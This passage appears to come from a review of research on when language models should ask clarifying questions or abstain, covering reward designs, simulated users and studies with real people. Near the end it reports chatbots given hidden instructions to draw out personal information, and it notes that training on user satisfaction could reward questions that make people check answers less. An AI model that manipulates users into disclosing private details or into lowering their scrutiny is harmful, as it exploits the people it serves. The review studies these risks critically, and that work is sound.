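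In product search, where a simulated customer has one particular item in mind, asking questions brought almost no net benefit. Llama 4 Maverick did best of the three models tested, with 2.39 questions and a normalized regret of 0.99. Grok 4.1 Fast asked 2.87 questions and had a regret of 2.01, much worse than recommending a product immediately.

RegretBench can't detect the kind of over-asking found on Abg-CoQA. Ta and colleagues kept only requests where clarification would change the answer, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model questions users whose requests are clear. They also chose the penalties used in scoring, and note that a high-stakes application might reasonably want more confirmation.

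### Penalizing an unnecessary "I don't know"

One remedy is to penalize the model only when it holds back for no reason. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, tested this on a related problem, questions that are clear but can't be answered from the information given, such as finding the value of x² + y when y isn't defined. The model should say that it doesn't know and identify what is missing, which is close to asking a clarifying question.

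They trained Qwen2.5 3B with SFT and then GRPO, on a mix of about 30% unanswerable and 70% answerable questions. For an unanswerable question, the model earned 0.3 for abstaining and another 0.7 for correctly identifying what was missing. For an answerable one, it earned 1 for the right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The researchers varied the penalty for abstaining when the question was answerable:

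| Version | Abstained on answerable questions | Answerable questions right | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Identified what was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.8% | 48.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| No penalty | 36.2% | 46.1% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 22.8% | 57.1% | 63.9% | 50.4% |
| Penalty of 1 | 20.4% | 57.2% | 68.1% | 55.1% |

The incentives explain most of this. Let u be the probability that a question is unanswerable, s the model's chance of getting it right if it is answerable, and k the penalty. If the model can always identify what is missing, abstaining earns more than answering when

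u > (s + k) / (1 + s + k).

For a hard question with s at 0.2, the threshold is 17% with no penalty, 41% with a penalty of 0.5 and 55% with a penalty of 1. Without a penalty, a model that is unlikely to be right loses almost nothing by abstaining, so it abstains on slight suspicion.

The full penalty reduced unnecessary abstention by nearly 16 percentage points, but it also reduced justified abstention by about 14 points. Raising the penalty from 0.5 to 1 made the model abstain more often on unanswerable questions, which is the opposite of the effect expected from the formula and may just be variation between training runs.

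The training data had an even larger effect. When Liang and colleagues left unanswerable questions out of training, the model abstained on only 0.5% of answerable ones and got 67.5% of them right, about 10 points more than the final version. But it also abstained on only 4.4% of unanswerable questions. They describe the final model as preserving its performance on answerable questions, which is true compared with the untrained model but not with the model trained without unanswerable questions.

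A chat assistant would probably need a smaller penalty than this, because a user who gets an unnecessary question can still get the answer by replying, while a user who gets an unnecessary "I don't know" gets no answer.

### Separate rewards for when to ask and what to ask

Li and colleagues call their training method CIGAsk. It uses GRPO with a reward for the final answer and two more for asking. One concerns what the model asks. A frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply, and the question earns

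0.3 × log(probability with the reply ÷ probability without it),

with the logarithm limited to between −0.5 and 2. The copy stays frozen so that the standard doesn't shift as the model learns. When the researchers used the current model instead, the F1 score for answers that followed a question dropped from 76.8 to 35.9.

The other reward depends on when the model asks, and it uses human labels of which questions are ambiguous. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous question and loses 0.3 for failing to. It loses 0.3 for asking about a clear question and gets nothing extra for answering one directly. Li and colleagues call this last feature the asymmetry, and it makes the reward more favorable to asking. If the model assigns probability a to a question being ambiguous, asking earns 0.3a − 0.3(1 − a) on average and not asking earns −0.3a, so asking is better once a exceeds one third.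 If answering a clear question directly also earned 0.3, the threshold would be one half.

They trained Qwen2.5 7B on PACIFIC with GPT-4o as the user, then removed each reward in turn:

| Rewards for asking | Asked on ambiguous questions | Asked on clear questions | F1, all answers | F1, answers after a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 87.3% | 26.0% | 79.5 | 76.8 |
| Only what to ask | 17.1% | 3.6% | 73.6 | 73.3 |
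| Only when to ask | 76.3% | 16.7% | 74.4 | 70.0 |
| Neither | 8.7% | 3.5% | 68.3 | 65.7 |

The reward for when to ask accounts for most of the clarifying questions, and the reward for what to ask makes them more useful. Using both gave the best answers but also the most needless questions. If 16% of users' questions are ambiguous, as in the PACIFIC training data, the version with both rewards would ask for clarification on about 14 ambiguous questions and 22 clear ones in every 100, so about six in ten of its requests would be unnecessary. It still distinguishes ambiguous questions from clear ones far better than CollabLLM did on Abg-CoQA.

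Part of the reason may be that the two rewards pull against each other on clear questions. A reply that makes the correct answer 2.7 times as probable earns 0.3, enough to cancel the penalty for a needless question, and a more revealing reply can earn up to 0.6. GPT-4o knew exactly what the user meant, so its reply could help even if the question had been clear. (The method rescales the two kinds of reward separately before combining them, so these sums are only a rough guide.)

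F1 doesn't penalize questions either. The full version asked questions in about 30 more conversations out of 100 than the version with only the reward for what to ask, and it scored 5.9 points higher. If we treat F1 as the chance of a right answer and assume one question in each of those extra conversations, the extra questions are worth asking as long as c is below about 0.4.

The trained model rarely asked clarifying questions on unfamiliar material, doing so for 5.6% of questions from TriviaQA and 9.4% from NQ-Open. When it had to answer directly, it did as well as the original model. The main obstacle to using the method for ordinary chat is that every training request must be reliably labeled as ambiguous or not.

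### A small model to decide, a frozen one to write

Khebour and Krishnaswamy separate the decision to ask or answer from the writing. Their method, BACE, freezes the model they had trained to imitate a perfect questioner in the shop game. At each turn, the frozen model writes both a question and an answer. A small added network, the chooser, estimates how well the episode will turn out with each and picks the better one. The chooser also receives information about which items are still possible given the customer's replies. Training adjusts only the chooser, so it can't make the model's wording worse.

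They compared it with two reinforcement learning methods, GRPO and ArCHer, which started from the same imitation model but also changed how it writes. The last two columns give the share of episodes in which the model stopped after exactly the right number of questions.

| Method | Score | Episodes needing two questions | Episodes needing three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.938 | 89.1% | 66.7% |
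| GRPO | 0.926 | 70.2% | 35.0% |
| ArCHer | 0.918 | 64.7% | 34.2% |
| BACE | 0.940 | 85.3% | 83.3% |

GRPO and ArCHer made the imitation model worse, mostly because it stopped asking questions too early. In one of GRPO's five runs, the model stopped asking second questions partway through training. BACE avoided this but scored only 0.002 above imitation. There is better evidence that the chooser helps from a weaker writer, trained without the artificial examples, which scored 0.908 alone and 0.945 with a trained chooser.

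The experiment provides little evidence about over-asking in chat. When a reference in this game is clear, the model gets a list of only one item, so it can see that no question is needed. None of the trained methods asked one in that case. More than 99% of the chooser's decisions followed a single rule, which was to ask while more than one item remained. That rule is right when the penalty is 0.1 per question, but the researchers didn't test whether the chooser would learn a different one under a higher penalty.

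### Models that stop too early

Training can also leave a model asking too few questions. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* describes experiments with image requests. The researchers took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed 1 to 15 details from each, and rewrote the rest as a short request. They trained Qwen3 8B to ask a simulated user questions and then write a full description, and rewarded it for the share of the missing details it recovered.

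With a patient user and one question per missing detail, training raised recovery from 27.7% to 78.2%. When the trained model could ask up to twice as many questions but stop at any point, it asked fewer. Across two trained models and two kinds of simulated user, the average number of questions fell by 0.45 to 4.78, and recovery fell by 7 to 13 percentage points. The original model stopped even sooner, so training still helped.

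The reward didn't penalize questions, so a penalty can't explain why the models stopped asking too early. A more likely reason is that they trained only in the condition with a fixed number of questions, so they learned what to ask but never practiced deciding when they had asked enough. "Too early" is also relative to the number of details the researchers had removed, and the models couldn't know that number.

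Training with simulated users who lost patience didn't help either. With impatient users and a fixed number of questions, the model trained on impatient users recovered 65.9% of the details, compared with 69.1% for the model trained on patient users.

The researchers then ran a preregistered experiment in which 76 participants completed 456 rounds. In each round, the participant looked at a photograph, wrote a request for an image like it, and answered the assistant's questions until they chose to stop, up to a limit of 15. Half of each person's rounds used the original model and half used the one trained on patient simulated users.

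| Average per round | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in the questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in the description's similarity to the reference | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Gain in the image's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

People answered fewer questions with the trained model, finished sooner and got a closer match. Its questions were about 21 words longer and drew longer answers, so each one took more effort. The researchers suggest that participants stopped once they felt they had conveyed enough. Participants might instead have tired of the longer questions, but the trained model also did better when the researchers compared rounds with the same number of answers, at least for rounds with three to five answers.

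Letting users stop when another question no longer seems worth answering avoids having to set a penalty for each question. The assistant still has to ask its best questions first, and users may still get a first question when their request was already clear. The participants also had an unusually easy job, because they could answer almost any question by looking at the photograph in front of them.

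## Do the gains hold with real people, and what does being asked do to them?

Simulated users usually answer every question and rarely mind being asked, while real people get tired, change their minds and sometimes give wrong answers. Several studies with real participants come closer to ordinary chat than the image experiment did. Good questions mostly helped people in these studies, but in one, people who had answered questions checked the result less carefully.

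### Writing a document with CollabLLM

Wu and colleagues recruited 201 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, to write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. Participants chose a topic and made notes by answering at least six planning questions. Each then worked with one of three unnamed assistants: plain Llama 3.1 8B, the same model prompted to ask questions, or CollabLLM, a model trained with simulated conversations. At the end, they rated the document and the interaction from 1 to 10.

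| | Plain Llama | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Rated the document 8 or higher | 88.5% | 91.4% |
| Rated the document 9 or higher | 39.3% | 56.9% |
| Found the assistant highly engaging | 42.6% | 63.8% |

The paper reports that CollabLLM increased user satisfaction by 17.6%. That is exactly the gap between 39.3% and 56.9%, so it seems to be the percentage-point difference between the shares of people who gave their document a top rating, not a rise in the average score. The percentages would fit 24 of 61 people giving a top rating to plain Llama's documents and 33 of 58 giving one to CollabLLM's. A gap of that size could still be due to chance. The evidence that people found CollabLLM more engaging is a little stronger.

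Participants spent 10.4% less time with CollabLLM than with plain Llama, and 15.6% less than with Llama prompted to ask questions. These figures imply that the prompt made the work take about 6% longer. One participant complained that the prompted model "asked me the same questions over and over". There was a similar complaint that CollabLLM asked for information the participant had already given. Both complaints are about failing to use a reply, a weakness that earlier experiments also found. One participant had the opposite complaint about plain Llama, that it "just agreed with me on pretty much everything".

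The study's instructions suited an assistant that asks questions. Participants had to complete at least eight exchanges, share their notes gradually and make a genuine effort, for example by answering the assistant's questions. Someone happy with the second draft had to carry on, so the time saved doesn't show how soon people would have finished if free to stop. The rating scale also counted useful follow-up questions as a mark of a good assistant. The results are therefore stronger evidence that CollabLLM asks more usefully than a prompted model does, and weaker evidence that people want an assistant to ask.

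### Simulated users and real ones

Suh and colleagues adapted this writing task to test whether the choice of simulated user affects how well an assistant later works with real people. Their 283 participants saw replies from two assistants side by side, chose one reply, and continued the conversation from it for at least five turns. The assistants were the original small Qwen model and the two trained versions described earlier.

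| Comparison | Share of choices won by the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the role-playing user, against the original | 50.6% | 46.5% to 54.9% |
| Trained with the user based on real messages, against the original | 58.1% | 54.3% to 61.8% |
| Trained with the user based on real messages, against the one trained with the role-playing user | 57.3% | 53.4% to 61.1% |

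Training with the role-playing user brought no detectable benefit with real people, even though the assistant had improved greatly with that simulated user. Participants often described the resulting assistant as thorough but stiff and full of bullet points. They found the one trained with the more realistic simulated user more personal and more attentive to context.

Making the role-playing user more realistic helped somewhat. On WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, the assistant trained with the basic role-player beat the original 55.4% of the time. This rose to 59.9% when the simulated conversations opened with a real user's message, and to 61.3% when the role-player had a persona, such as an impatient user. With the simulator trained on real messages, the figure was 68.4%. Using a larger model as the role-player brought no significant improvement, apparently because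 a more capable model doesn't behave more like a user unless it has learned from users. A larger simulator trained on real messages raised the figure to 75.0%.

CollabLLM's training also used a role-playing user, yet people rated it higher than plain Llama. The two studies differ in their models, their rewards and what participants judged. In the study by Suh and colleagues, participants made each choice on a single turn, so a question that would have helped two turns later could easily be rejected. CollabLLM's participants gave their final ratings after the whole conversation. Neither study measured the clarifying questions separately, so neither shows whether training with a more realistic simulator would lead a model to ask better ones.

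### Good and poor questions in search

In a study of search, *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020), people looked for a product while an experimental system asked them questions about it. They answered 11 to 21 questions on average, and most continued until they reached the product, though some stopped because they were tired or the questions were irrelevant. Between 66% and 84% found the system helpful. People looking for a particular product may be more patient than people who want a quick answer from a chat assistant.

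Between 12% and 17% of the answers contradicted the description of the product the person was looking for. Such mistakes make asking less useful. Suppose 15% of replies to a clarifying question are wrong, so that q, the chance of being right after the reply, is at most 0.85. With two equally likely readings and a penalty of 0.1 for asking, asking is worth 0.60 instead of 0.90. That is still much better than guessing, which is worth 0. But the assistant should ask only when it is less than 80% sure of its guess, compared with less than 95% if replies were perfect. So a model trained with simulated users who never make mistakes will tend to ask too often.

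Zou, Sun and colleagues compared questions of different quality in *Asking Clarifying Questions*. They gave 89 people web search tasks, such as finding out about Bellevue, Washington, before a vacation. A good question was "Which Bellevue are you interested in?", with a list of places to choose from. A middling one asked whether they wanted Bellevue in Nebraska. A poor one asked what they would like to know about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York. The table compares sessions without questions to sessions with questions of only one quality.

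| Questions shown | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | Positive about helpfulness | Negative about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.33 | 25% | 50% |
| Poor only | 3.00 | 22% | 70% |
| Middling only | 3.63 | 50% | 33% |
| Good only | 3.65 | 72% | 12% |

With good questions, people also found more correct pages per session (2.96 against 1.86 without questions) but took longer (90 seconds against 67). No difference in search behavior between the two kinds of session was statistically significant, so the figures give only a rough idea of the effect.

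A good question did little to make up for an earlier poor one. Satisfaction averaged 2.97 in sessions where both questions were poor, 3.04 where a good question followed a poor one, and 3.33 where both were good. Zou and colleagues say that a good follow-up alleviates the harm, but the gain was only 0.07 on a five-point scale.

An earlier study by Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2023), *Users Meet Clarifying Questions*, also found that good questions improved satisfaction and search performance. It found that middling and poor questions were both harmful, and suggested that users might do better with no question in those cases. The two studies' findings differ on middling questions but match on good and poor ones.

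In the Bellevue study, the question appeared above the search results, where people could ignore it. A chat assistant that asks before answering gives the user nothing else to read, so a poor question probably does more harm in chat. This is another reason to guess first and then add a question if a wrong guess would be easy to discard.

People also tend to favor answers when they see only the next message. In *What Makes a Question Curious?*, Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026) showed 50 participants real users' messages with three replies: a direct answer, an ordinary question about the task or whether to continue, and a question meant to encourage reflection. Participants most often preferred the direct answer. They were more open to questions when the user wanted advice or help with creative work or research than when the user wanted an explanation. This fits the argument about single-turn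 labels, though many of the messages may not have needed a question.

### Feeling understood and checking less

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined what people do with an assistant's answer after it has asked them questions. Each of the 180 participants used an assistant for three everyday decisions from a set of six, such as renting an apartment or planning a trip to New York. Half got answers immediately, while the other half first answered two questions about each decision.

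Every decision had three parts, each with a stated requirement and an unstated preference. In one scenario, the user needs a smart lock installed within a week and may prefer to install it themselves or have someone else do it. The researchers wrote the answers in advance and put an error in two of the three answers each participant saw. A faulty answer might suit a user who wants to install the lock themselves but recommend one that takes two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen, so participants could find any error by checking the answer against them.

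| | Answer immediately | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Felt that the assistant understood what mattered (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt a need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

The researchers had chosen good questions from a larger set. Participants rated their usefulness at nearly 8 out of 10 and mostly found that they took little effort to answer, so irritation or fatigue can't explain the effects on checking.

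Participants who answered questions also spent less time reviewing correct answers (53 seconds against 76), so time saved on errors doesn't fully explain their faster reviews. They may have read faster because they had already thought about two of the three parts. The review times leave out the time spent answering questions, so these participants didn't necessarily finish sooner.

Participants were no worse at telling correct answers from faulty ones when the assistant asked questions. They accepted correct answers 22 percentage points more often than faulty ones without questions, and 24 points more often with them. But with questions, they accepted more answers of both kinds. Part of this increase came from answers that suited people better, which is what questions are meant to achieve. The share of answers that participants asked to change for reasons of preference fell from 19% to 11%.

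This better fit also makes the results for faulty answers harder to interpret. A participant who got an immediate answer might have rejected it because it assumed the wrong preference, without noticing the error. Participants later said they had noticed the planted error in 50% of the faulty answers given immediately and 40% of those given after clarifying questions, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

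A comparison within the group that answered questions gives clearer evidence. These participants accepted 60% of answers when the error was in a part the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it was in another part. They also identified the error in a written request less often when it was in a part they had discussed (23% against 37%). People who got immediate answers accepted 39%, close to the 43%, so most of the extra acceptance was in the parts covered by the questions.

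Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. When users answer a question and see their reply reflected in the assistant's response, that part of the decision may feel settled, as it does after grounding between people. Or users may look less closely at that part because it matches the preference they just gave.

The experiment can't separate these explanations because whenever the assistant asked a question, its answer also followed the participant's choice. When it didn't ask, the software chose one of the two options at random, which would suit people about half the time. Separating the explanations would take one group whose answers matched their preferences without the assistant asking anything, perhaps because they had filled in a form days earlier, and another group who were asked questions that had no effect on the answer. The researchers kept asking and matching together because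 that is how people encounter clarifying questions in real assistants.

### Satisfaction as a training signal

Whichever explanation is right, the result complicates training on people's reactions. A developer could replace simulated users with real ones and reward a question if the user later rates the conversation highly or accepts the answer unchanged. Both signals would have favored asking in this experiment, even though two thirds of the answers in each group broke a stated requirement.

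Each group saw 270 answers, 180 of them faulty. The acceptance rates imply that the group that answered questions accepted about 37 more answers than the other, and that about 23 of those 37 were faulty. The proportion is high because the researchers planted many errors, and a real assistant would presumably make fewer. But a model trained on acceptance would be rewarded equally for all 37. It could learn to ask questions that make people feel understood, whether or not their replies improve the answer.

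Satisfaction still has some value as a measure, since the answers did fit people's preferences better, but how much it should count depends on the task. The writer's own opinion is a reasonable standard for a personal essay, so the ratings in CollabLLM's study mean more than they would for a car purchase with a delivery deadline. For tasks with firm requirements, the reward also needs a separate check that the final answer meets them. CollabLLM's reward includes such a check for mathematics and code, but its engagement rating doesn't depend on passing it.

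Zheng and colleagues also suggest having the assistant check most carefully the parts of an answer that draw on the user's replies, where people seem least likely to catch a mistake. Another suggestion is to prompt users to compare the answer with their original requirements, though that takes users more time.

### Questions about personal details

The details that make an answer more useful are often personal. Advice about a medicine may depend on the user's age and other illnesses, and advice about a dispute at home may depend on things the user would rather not type. Borah and colleagues include "privacy probing" as a problem category in their classification of assistants' questions, and warn that questions can pressure people to disclose sensitive information, especially about health, identity or relationships.

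Chatbots can be designed to draw out such information. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan and Such, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 502 people in which chatbots with hidden instructions to encourage disclosure obtained significantly more personal information than ordinary ones. The most effective strategies drew on the social side of privacy while keeping people's sense of risk low. This suggests that users' comfort with a question is a poor guide to whether answering it is safe, although the trial didn't test ordinary clarifying questions.

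Training could unintentionally push an assistant in this direction. The rewards described in earlier sections penalize questions only for their number or length, if at all, and not for how private the answers are. A simulated user also has nothing to lose by answering.

In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that developers could use training like theirs to make a model collect personal information that a task doesn't require. Their reward offers some protection because it gives credit only for details that were in the user's original, complete request. They recommend that developers restrict what an assistant may ask for, audit questions on sensitive subjects and give users a clear way to decline.

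The writing studies can't show how people react to personal questions. Wu and colleagues asked participants to leave out identifying details and suggested they invent a character for the personal statement. Suh and colleagues chose writing tasks partly to avoid collecting such details. Letting people decline a question helps only if the assistant then does its best without the information, which Gemini 2.5 Flash seldom did in the ClarifyMT-Bench tests.
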